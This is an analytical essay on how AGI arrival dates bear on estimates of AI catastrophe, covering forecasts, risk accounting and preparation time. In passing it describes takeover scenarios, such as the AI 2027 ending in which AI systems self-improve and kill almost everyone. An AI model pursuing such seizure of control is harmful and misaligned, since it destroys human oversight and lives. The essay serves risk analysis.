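# Whether short AI timelines should raise or lower estimates of AI catastrophe

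## The question and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Many who expect AGI within a few years also put a high probability on catastrophe. They usually argue that the world would have less time to prepare. Others think an early arrival would be safer.

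Suppose someone who had expected AGI in 2045 learned for certain that it would arrive in 2028. Should that person think catastrophe more likely, less likely, or about as likely as before? This question is about what to believe, which is separate from what to do. A person can think a later AGI would be safer and still doubt that any attempt at delay would work. But most of the arguments come from disputes over whether companies should slow down, so they tend to be mixed with advice.

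### Terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI arrives. Short means within about five years, medium about ten, and long twenty or more. People also use the word for other milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until some system has a given ability from the time until AI affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until AI systems are visibly in charge. The last of these is AI takeover, one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend and respect human values. Most people who fear a takeover fear one by a very capable system that is not aligned.

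Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. This definition of takeoff goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts years. These labels can mislead, as Ajeya Cotra points out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because people with the very shortest timelines tend to forecast a weaker form of AGI, which would take longer to reach superintelligence. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event of the next ten years, yet one would report a short timeline with a slow takeoff and the other a medium timeline with a fast one. Cotra also suspects that most people who dismiss the risk expect no takeoff at all, and think AI that automates scientific research would speed up discovery modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

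### When forecasters expect AGI

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is narrower than AGI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI.

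The group reached these forecasts only recently. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest influence on the group's change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR judged that progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, was about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it), and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, and the group does not yet know why the model failed.

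Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median for full automation at 2040. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), where they disagreed mainly about a feedback loop. If AI systems get better at AI research, they may use a fixed stock of chips more and more efficiently, improve themselves again, and compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel's view is closer to Kokotajlo's, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

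The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It polled AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

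An even chance by 2050, conditional on an event with an 80% probability, is roughly a 40% chance outright, so the panel's unconditional odds reach one half somewhat later than 2050. The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is progressing. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

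A survey from February 2026 falls between these extremes. It polled people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not it was used to do so.

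Differences of definition explain only some of the gap between 2033 and 2050. The February definition includes physical jobs, which several respondents said had pushed their dates later, yet it has the earlier date. It also requires machines to do a job more cheaply than human workers, while the Institute allows up to five times the human cost. It is looser in other ways, because it leaves out up to a tenth of roles and does not require top-tenth performance in the rest. Who answered probably matters more. People who think AGI is far off have less reason to build a career around its dangers, so a gathering of people who have built such careers will lean towards early dates and, for much the same reason, towards high estimates of risk.

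### Less time, more danger

On the common view, AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability, people need to solve certain problems before then, and an earlier date leaves them fewer years to do it. Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). In 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, a change Alexander thought was something of an overreaction. If the new forecast was right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Borrowing a phrase from worried researchers, Alexander writes that companies that advance AI "burn timeline", even when the chatbots they release hurt nobody.

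Several writers stated this view more specifically in autumn 2026. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in a very bad position. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that the current trajectory leads within a year to superintelligence able to overthrow the government, and a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

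Christiano's second figure already contains an assumption about how developers will behave, as do many similar estimates. Someone with a short timeline may give a high estimate of risk because they expect AGI soon, expect developers to rush, or think alignment is hard no matter when AGI arrives. Only the first is a reason for someone else to become more worried on learning that AGI is near.

### OpenAI's "safest quadrant"

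The best-known statement of the opposing view came from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in it. In February 2023, three months after the company released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Altman laid out four possibilities, with AGI arriving soon or late and takeoff being slow or fast, and wrote that many at the company considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest. The document's reasons for wanting AGI early were that coordination between developers seemed easier on a short timeline, and that takeoff seemed likely to be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning spare computing power that a new method could use all at once. A slow takeoff would give people more time to work out safety by experiment and to adapt. OpenAI defined AGI here as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a looser standard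 than any in the surveys above.

An early commenter on *Planning for AGI and Beyond* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, wondered whether Altman was rationalising what he wanted to do anyway, and objected that releasing ChatGPT had made coordination worse. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, described the reasoning as a trade in which developers use up a lot of time now to gain a little more time later, when research is worth more. He doubted that they would gain that time, that it would be worth the time lost, and that companies and governments would all do their part when the moment came. The first two of these doubts bear directly on what to believe about an early AGI. The suspicion about motive affects how far to trust Altman, but not whether his claim is true.

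Later in 2023 Hadshar and Lintz, two writers with no connection to OpenAI, set out the strongest version of the case they could construct. They aimed for a text in which Altman would recognise his own reasoning. Neither of them fully accepted it, though both came away thinking it stronger than they had expected. They made one amendment at the start, which was to speak of a slow and *continuous* takeoff, one without sudden jumps in ability. Their reconstruction then runs in four steps:

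- A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, jumpy one, because safety work and regulation can keep pace and developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
- Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
- Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, since researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and lawmakers, who mostly respond to what they can see, have something to respond to.
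- This path is survivable. The authors, who had no technical background, said they understood this step least.

Hadshar and Lintz also granted that if takeoff were equally slow at either date, the long timeline would be safer, because it offers just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Read literally, Altman's sentence ranks a short timeline with a slow takeoff above a long timeline with a slow takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz argued instead that a short timeline is the better bet because it makes a slow takeoff more probable.

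A later AGI can be safer at any given takeoff speed and still be riskier overall, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a slow takeoff carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if AGI comes early and 10% if it comes late, while a fast takeoff carries 50% early and 45% late. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 80% for an early AGI and 40% for a late one, the early risk is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%, and the late risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 45% = 31%. If the chance of a slow takeoff is instead 60% for both dates, the early risk is higher, at 29% against 24%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether an early date makes a slow takeoff more likely, and by how much. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, expects the opposite correlation, with slower takeoffs accompanying later arrivals.

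OpenAI has since moved further towards gradualism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company no longer expects AGI to come as a single breakthrough and now treats its development as a series of steady improvements. This is in slight tension with the 2023 argument, because an early date does less to secure a gradual takeoff if progress will be gradual whenever AGI comes.

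### The links between date and risk

AGI's arrival date affects estimates of catastrophe in several ways, and people disagree about the direction of some of them. AGI cannot cause a catastrophe by 2035 unless it exists by then, so a short timeline raises any estimate with a deadline. An early arrival also leaves less time for safety research and for building laws and institutions, which counts against it. But waiting has its own dangers, which count in favour of an early arrival. If AI systems end up doing most alignment research themselves, the arrival date should matter less either way. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that only the last few years before AGI matter much, because only then do researchers know what kind of system they have to align. An early AGI would probably grow out of today's language models, which some researchers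 think are easier to align than whatever might replace them, and that would lower the risk. People who favour an early date also expect a smaller compute overhang and fewer, perhaps more cautious, developers to lower it. There is no agreement on how timing affects the value of warning shots, which are visible AI failures short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act. A long wait leaves more years in which one could happen, but some advocates of speed hope that moving fast now would lengthen the gap between the first frightening incident and the systems that could do irreversible harm.

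## How an arrival date enters a risk estimate

Public estimates of the danger from AI often come without a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes three familiar ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". None of the three, as quoted, has a deadline, and it isn't clear whether any takes the arrival of AGI for granted. Paul Christiano, who is often asked for such a figure, warns in *My views on "doom"* (2023) that the question has many versions. Two people could both answer 20%, one meaning "by 2035" and the other meaning "ever". If both learned that AGI would arrive in 2028, the first might have to change their estimate a lot and the second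 perhaps not at all.

To see why, split the estimate by arrival date. For each possible date, take the probability that AGI arrives then, and multiply it by the risk given arrival, which is the probability of catastrophe on the supposition that AGI arrives at that date. The sum of these products is the eventual risk:

eventual risk = Σ P(AGI arrives at date *t*) × P(catastrophe, given arrival at *t*)

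Risk by a stated year *T* needs one more factor, because AGI could arrive before the deadline and the catastrophe after it:

risk by *T* = Σ P(AGI arrives at *t*) × P(catastrophe, given arrival at *t*) × P(it happens before *T*, given both)

Both lines follow from the ordinary rules of probability, so people who disagree about everything else can accept them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar breakdown as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". There is little empirical evidence about the inputs, and Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts mostly supply their best guesses. The formula can't improve those guesses, but it shows which of them should change when the timeline does.

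The first input is a probability distribution over arrival dates. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down and that people should plan for a wide range. When Ord wrote, even Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution was wide. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone with a distribution like this who hears good evidence for 2028 shifts probability toward that year from other years.

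### Lifland's table from 2022

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland publicly filled in such a table in response to an online question about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. He called his answer exploratory and his numbers very rough. They are now useful as a worked example but not as a forecast, because he gave only a 9% chance of AGI before 2030, and he and his colleagues now give at least a 35% chance of something stronger than AGI before 2028.

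| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk given arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The risk column falls by only five points a row. Lifland explained this by dividing the half of futures that go well into three kinds. In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out not to be very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, so the date hardly matters. In another 20%, people solve alignment mostly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. He thought extra years would help most here, but he wasn't sure how much, because a longer timeline might leave less time to study powerful systems. In the last 20%, the technical work succeeds with strong help from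 governance and coordination. Lifland was unsure whether a later date would help or hurt here, since developers with no interest in alignment might have taken the lead by then, but he guessed it would help slightly. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

If someone accepts Lifland's risk column and then becomes certain that AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2030, all the weight moves to the second row, and their estimate of the eventual risk rises from about 50% to 60%. No other change of timeline could move the estimate much further, because it is a weighted average of the figures in the risk column, which range from 45% to 65%.

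If catastrophe follows arrival promptly, the move raises risk by 2040 from about 21% (0.65 + 4.80 + 15.40 in the original table) to 60%. That is an increase of about 39 points, compared with about 10 for the other estimate.

Most of those 39 points come from the earlier arrival date alone. Lifland's table already contained a 29.6% chance of a catastrophe from an AGI that arrived after 2040, and bringing the arrival forward puts that probability inside the deadline. The remaining 9.55 points are the rise in eventual risk, and only they reflect a belief that early AGI is more dangerous. If every figure in the risk column were 50.45%, the danger would not depend on the arrival date. Moving all the weight to 2025–2030 would then leave the eventual risk unchanged, but risk by 2040 would still rise from about 19% to 50%.

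The size of this effect depends on the deadline. If one person expects AGI in 2033 and another expects it in 2050, the effect should make their estimates of risk by 2040 differ a lot. It should hardly change their estimates of risk by 2100, because both expect AGI long before then. So when a survey finds that people with short timelines report more risk, part of the pattern may come from the deadline in the question.

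### How long after arrival

The 60% figure for 2040 assumed that catastrophe would soon follow AI's arrival, but forecasters also disagree about that lag. It is fairly short in the scenario *AI 2027*. As Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), in the scenario's worse ending AI systems improve themselves to superintelligence during 2027, start rapidly building robots and factories in 2028, and kill almost everyone in 2030. They wait because they are in no hurry and want to be nearly certain they can survive without people. A three-year lag would have little effect on an estimate of risk by 2040 but a large effect on an estimate of risk by 2029.

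Scott Alexander allows for a much longer gap in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the point of no return as the moment when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. Most of his uncertainty is about how quickly AI would spread through the economy and whether superintelligence would depend on that spread.

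If AGI arrives in 2030 and carries Lifland's 60% risk, Alexander's gap would place only half of that risk before 2040, so the risk of catastrophe by then would be about 30%. The 21% from the original table would shrink by more than half, because most of it came from AGI arriving during the 2030s, less than ten years before the deadline. This calculation is crude because Alexander's gap is an average over all futures, and the gap may well be shorter in those that end in catastrophe, which would raise the 30%. But a long gap does weaken the connection between an early AGI and an early catastrophe, and it has no direct effect on the eventual risk.

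### The chance that AGI never comes

Lifland's weights add up to 100%, so his table assigns no probability to a future without AGI. Many people think such a future is possible. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and thinks AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Their estimate of the risk this century is 8%. If they learn that AGI is coming in 2028, their estimate rises to 10%, although they have learned nothing about how dangerous AGI is.

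The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this structure to explain why a reasonable person might expect to become more worried about AI over time. Normally, someone who can predict which way their opinion will move should move it now. But when a small risk depends on something likely, such as AGI arriving by a certain date, a person can expect to learn that they face the risk before learning whether they are safe. In the example, their estimate has an 80% chance of rising from 8% to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero. The average is still 8%, as it should be, but a rise is four times as likely as a fall.

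Someone who had hoped AGI might never come is right to be more worried when it looks imminent. But the increase in their risk estimate is limited, because it can come only from the probability they had given to AGI never arriving. For someone already sure AGI would come eventually, that probability was zero, so this effect doesn't raise their estimate.

### Date, evidence and cause

So far the risk column has stayed fixed while the weights moved. Whether that is legitimate depends on what the person has learned, and people often run together three different questions:

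- How likely is catastrophe if AGI happens to arrive early?
- How likely is it given the evidence that made someone expect an early AGI?
- How likely is it if someone makes AGI arrive earlier than it would have?

Each figure in Lifland's risk column is conditional only on when AGI arrives. It is an average of the risk across all the ways AGI might arrive in that period, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Two forecasters who agree about the danger in every scenario can therefore give different figures for the same date.

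Kokotajlo noticed this in his own answers to the 2022 question. He had put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived in 2025–2030 and 50% if it arrived in 2040–2060, and the second number was higher than he had expected. He still thought, as he had said before, that people would probably be OK if Ajeya Cotra and Christiano were right about timelines. If he had held Cotra's slower timeline, his overall estimate would have been below 50%. But supposing that AGI arrives in 2042 is different from supposing that Cotra was right. Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner, so when he imagined a 2042 arrival, he gave some probability to odd histories. In one, a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, which lasts fifteen years until North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheaper to make, there would be more unused computing power, and takeoff would be faster. He was unsure how dangerous such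 worlds were, but they felt worse to him than the world Cotra had in mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AGI arrives in 2042 because it was hard to build, and 60% if it arrives then because a ban broke down. A forecaster who had always expected AGI in the 2040s might put a 90% chance on the first explanation, which makes the risk given a 2042 arrival 42%. Someone who had expected it in 2027 might consider the two explanations equally likely and get 50%. Their estimates for 2042 differ even though they agree on the risk under each explanation.

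The effect should also appear for early arrival dates. To someone who expects AGI around 2050, arrival in 2028 suggests a sudden discovery that finds everyone unprepared, while someone who already expects it in 2028 sees it as a continuation of present trends. If the surprise is more dangerous, people with long timelines will assign a higher risk to early arrival than they would if they came to expect it. It is therefore unsafe to combine one forecaster's risk column with another's weights. The exercise with Lifland's table was fair only because it assumed that the risk column would stay the same when the weights changed.

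Unusual histories in which AGI arrives late aren't necessarily bad. The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, so for anyone who accepts it, in many of the worlds where AGI arrives in the 2040s, somebody deliberately slowed its development. Kokotajlo's example was a ban that held for years and then failed against a hostile state. Alexander imagines a well-designed agreement between the United States and China under which researchers test each generation of AI thoroughly before its release. Both would delay AGI, but they would leave the world in very different condition.

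Evidence for an early arrival date is usually evidence about other things too. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was evidence about the date and about how strongly AI speeds up its own development, which bears on takeoff. Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate the date in two ways. When they extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, they got a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. Their fuller model includes that feedback, and when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median moved to February 2027. Someone persuaded by either method would conclude that AGI is near, but someone persuaded by the feedback would also conclude that what follows may come very fast, and so would have more reason to raise the risk given arrival. The same team adds that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably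 be able to steal the training recipe. That prediction also depends on a belief about the state of security at the time, which can't be inferred from the date alone.

Forecasters often infer much else about the world from an arrival date. In one online exchange, a researcher who put the chance of a "singularity" by 2030 at about 15% asked which of his other views should change if his timelines were shorter. A commenter answered that at 50% he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress on alignment, fewer useful warning shots and "significantly higher p(doom)". The commenter then described how a slower future might look in 2035, with humans still in control of vast numbers of cheap proto-AGIs, minor disasters that had served as warnings, policymakers who knew the arguments, and ten times as many first-rate alignment researchers. The commenter thought that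 future would more likely than not turn out well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also pairs each of its scenarios with a description of the world at the time. Such descriptions may well be accurate, but lack of preparation, a fast takeoff and weak governments are separate claims, and a person could accept an early date and reject any of them.

### Making AGI arrive earlier

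An event can also lower a risk estimate by more than it lowers the risk itself, as Alexander's treatment of a pause in AI development shows. He put the risk of catastrophe at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and he now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a good one in time. If a pause removed the danger completely, his estimate ought to fall to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already hopeful. Longer timelines and more warning shots make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. News of a pause would therefore be reassuring both because the pause would reduce the risk and because it would be evidence of those favorable conditions. For the same reason, a forecaster who finds that futures with late AGI go better than those with early AGI can't conclude that delaying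 AGI would improve matters by the same amount.

Alexander's other reason again concerns deadlines. He expects a pause mostly to postpone the reckoning, perhaps for centuries. Delay alone would greatly lower an estimate of catastrophe by 2050, but it would not lower an estimate of whether catastrophe ever happens.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyzes when developing dangerous technology sooner changes the eventual risk of catastrophe. It studies technology in general. In the simplest case it discusses, progress is a series of risky experiments, and the danger of each doesn't depend on how many run at once. Running the same experiments sooner then changes when a catastrophe would happen, but not the chance that one ever happens. Halting before the advanced experiments would avoid their risk.

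In their main model, the danger in any year depends on the technology the world has at the time, so faster progress can make the near future more dangerous and the long run safer. Suppose the world must spend ten years at a stage with a 1% annual risk and ten more at a stage with a 3% annual risk, after which it is safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 10% in the first ten years and 33% overall. At double speed, the world passes through both stages in ten years. This raises the ten-year risk to about 18%, but lowers the overall risk to the same figure because there is no danger afterwards. An estimate that covered only the next decade would show the increase and miss the overall reduction.

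Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this depends on everything speeding up together. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast the rest of technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, the danger summed over all future years is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving. If its growth accelerates past a certain rate, the sum becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. People who fear that an early AGI would leave too little time to prepare have something like this second case in mind.

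*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar accounting to takeoff. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each advance to a stronger system and depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. The rest builds up each month that a dangerous system is in operation. Spreading the same advances over more months doesn't change the first part but adds to the second, so slowing down on its own would make catastrophe more likely. Slowing down helps only if safety research during the extra months removes more danger than those months add, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

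### What follows from the date alone

If moving AGI earlier changes neither the risk given arrival nor the time a catastrophe takes to follow, it cannot lower the risk of catastrophe by any given year. This holds under any theory of AI, because every catastrophe that would have happened by that year still does, and others may now happen by then too. The risk need not rise, however. If AGI moves from 2060 to 2050, the chance of catastrophe by 2040 is zero either way.

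The condition that other things stay fixed is essential, because an earlier arrival date can lower even the risk of catastrophe by a given year if AGI is also expected to be sufficiently safer. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Assuming the catastrophe would come promptly, their risk by 2040 is 30%. If they then become sure that AGI will arrive in 2028, by a route they consider much safer, with a 20% risk, their risk by 2040 falls to 20%.

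Eventual risk has no such default direction for someone who is sure that AGI will arrive at some point. News that it will arrive early raises their estimate only if the risk they now attach to an early arrival is higher than the average they held before, and an earlier date alone doesn't guarantee that. Someone who replied to Ord's essay gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years and listed "short timelines are riskier" among the reasons to concentrate on short timelines. That may be true, but it is a claim about how risk depends on the arrival date, so it has to rest on something that an early arrival would change, such as how much safety research gets done first or what kind of system AGI turns out to be.

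## What more years of preparation would buy

The usual case for thinking an early AGI more dangerous is that extra years would lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. More people could become safety researchers and produce results, governments could pass laws and build bodies to enforce them, and everyone else could adjust to weaker AI first. Forethought gives one of the fullest versions of this argument, comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It thinks takeover risk is "quite likely" lower on the longer timelines, though it calls its note rough and supports this claim with arguments, not measurements.

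The evidence is weaker for the later steps in the chain. People have counted researchers and papers, and the dates of laws are on record, but as Gan noted, no one has measured the last step, the effect of safety work on risk.

### Researchers and money

The AI safety field is small and growing quickly. A 2025 count found about 600 full-time staff in technical safety research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The person who made that count estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The number of technical staff grew by roughly 21% a year between 2010 and 2025.

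If that rate continued from the 620 technical staff on the 2025 list, the field would do about 1,700 person-years of work in 2026 and 2027, and about 20,500, twelve times as much, from 2026 through 2035. Half of the ten-year total would come in the last three years. Forethought relies on the same kind of compounding. Effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the field, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and Forethought thinks another decade or two of this is not implausible, though the movement could also fizzle out or drift from its aims.

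These headcounts are rough. The 2025 list covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics and Chinese groups, and it includes some broad institutes where only some of the staff work on safety. It counts 25 people at OpenAI, while Mentat, a site that comments on AI news, mentions a reported safety team of roughly 200. When estimates for a single company differ that much, the growth rate is probably more informative than the totals.

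Published research has grown even faster. Another project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with the last of the 2026 conferences still to come. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that it examined in full, the project could link only 150 to a known safety organisation or funder. Much of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the field's own institutions, whom the headcount would mostly miss.

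Funding has also jumped. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It can now move money fast, and approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it.

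More years would give the AI safety field time to hire people and develop their expertise. Coefficient Giving says organisations need calendar time to hire, expand and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to give tens of billions of dollars, with very few advisers able to find and vet projects. A spring 2026 review of the job market projected that training programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, but found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. The field can recruit some experienced people from elsewhere, but the rest will have to gain experience over time, and a bigger budget doesn't speed that up much.

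### Work that has to be done in order

Adding researchers speeds up only work that can be divided among them. One alignment researcher illustrated this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years means alignment fails, even if the added urgency somehow gets all 900 divisible person-years done.

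The 25-year figure is invented, but the researcher thinks real alignment work is partly like this. Many people can work at the same time on observing how today's models behave, but finding the right concepts for a theory of minds and goals may be harder to divide up. In the researcher's reading of the history of science, fields often form around subtly wrong ideas, and a new generation has to learn those ideas before it can see what to replace. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

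Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared serial work to a skyscraper whose storeys must go up in order, but he was least certain about this consideration, and his examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that because there may not be enough serial time, the field should pursue more plans at once and pick ones that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Someone replying to the toy model pointed out that when success depends on a few exceptional results, doubling the number of attempts can nearly double the best result. But each attempt may still need some minimum time.

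Most of the papers in the conference count look like shareable work. Of 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 were on training models to behave as intended. Only 27 were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so the real imbalance is smaller. Still, the growth figures are only limited reassurance for anyone who thinks that what safety research lacks is a theory.

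### Laws and the bodies that enforce them

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law of its kind, shows roughly how long legislation takes. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, except the date when the AI Office's full enforcement powers begin, which comes from ComplexDiscovery (2026).

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
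| Council and Parliament reach agreement | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| AI Office's full enforcement role begins | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules apply to high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates result from a postponement in 2026. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the EU wanted technical standards and support to be in place before enforcement began. So five years after the proposal, some of what regulators needed to apply the law still didn't exist.

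A law proposed in December 2026 and moving at this pace would enter into force in March 2030, and its enforcers would get their full powers in March 2032. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the law would come years too late. If AGI arrives in 2050, legislators could get their first attempt badly wrong and still have time to replace it.

Legislators can go faster. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the Council settled its position on the amendment containing the postponement on 13 March 2026, and that the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than five months later. The amendment also banned AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent. But amending a law is easier than creating one, and the EU had a law to amend because it started in 2021. A frightening incident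 might also speed governments up.

The table is good evidence that institutions are slow, but not of what they would achieve with more time. An AI law won't necessarily do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The products at issue in the AI Act's high-risk rules include medical devices, toys and lifts, which have little to do with an AI takeover.

### Time to get used to weaker AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify the risks a new AI system creates, look for responses, put them into practice and check whether they worked. A society is resilient to AI if it can keep doing this well, which is hard when the systems change quickly.

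Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading developer first shows that AI can do something dangerous, and lasts until such AI is widely available. The buffer can be short. Toner observes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, if a developer first releases a powerful model only to selected users, defenders can find computer security flaws and distribute repairs before attackers get the same ability. The delay also means that everyone else waits longer for the benefits.

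Society can't begin adapting to an AI capability until it exists, so an extra decade before AGI helps most if it brings a series of stronger systems, each in use for some time before the next. Suppose instead that AI stayed near its present level for nine years and then leapt to AGI in the tenth. Society would have adapted thoroughly to the AI of 2026, and some of that adaptation would still help, since better-defended software is also harder for a hostile AI to break into. But nobody would have had practice with systems stronger than those of 2026 and weaker than AGI.

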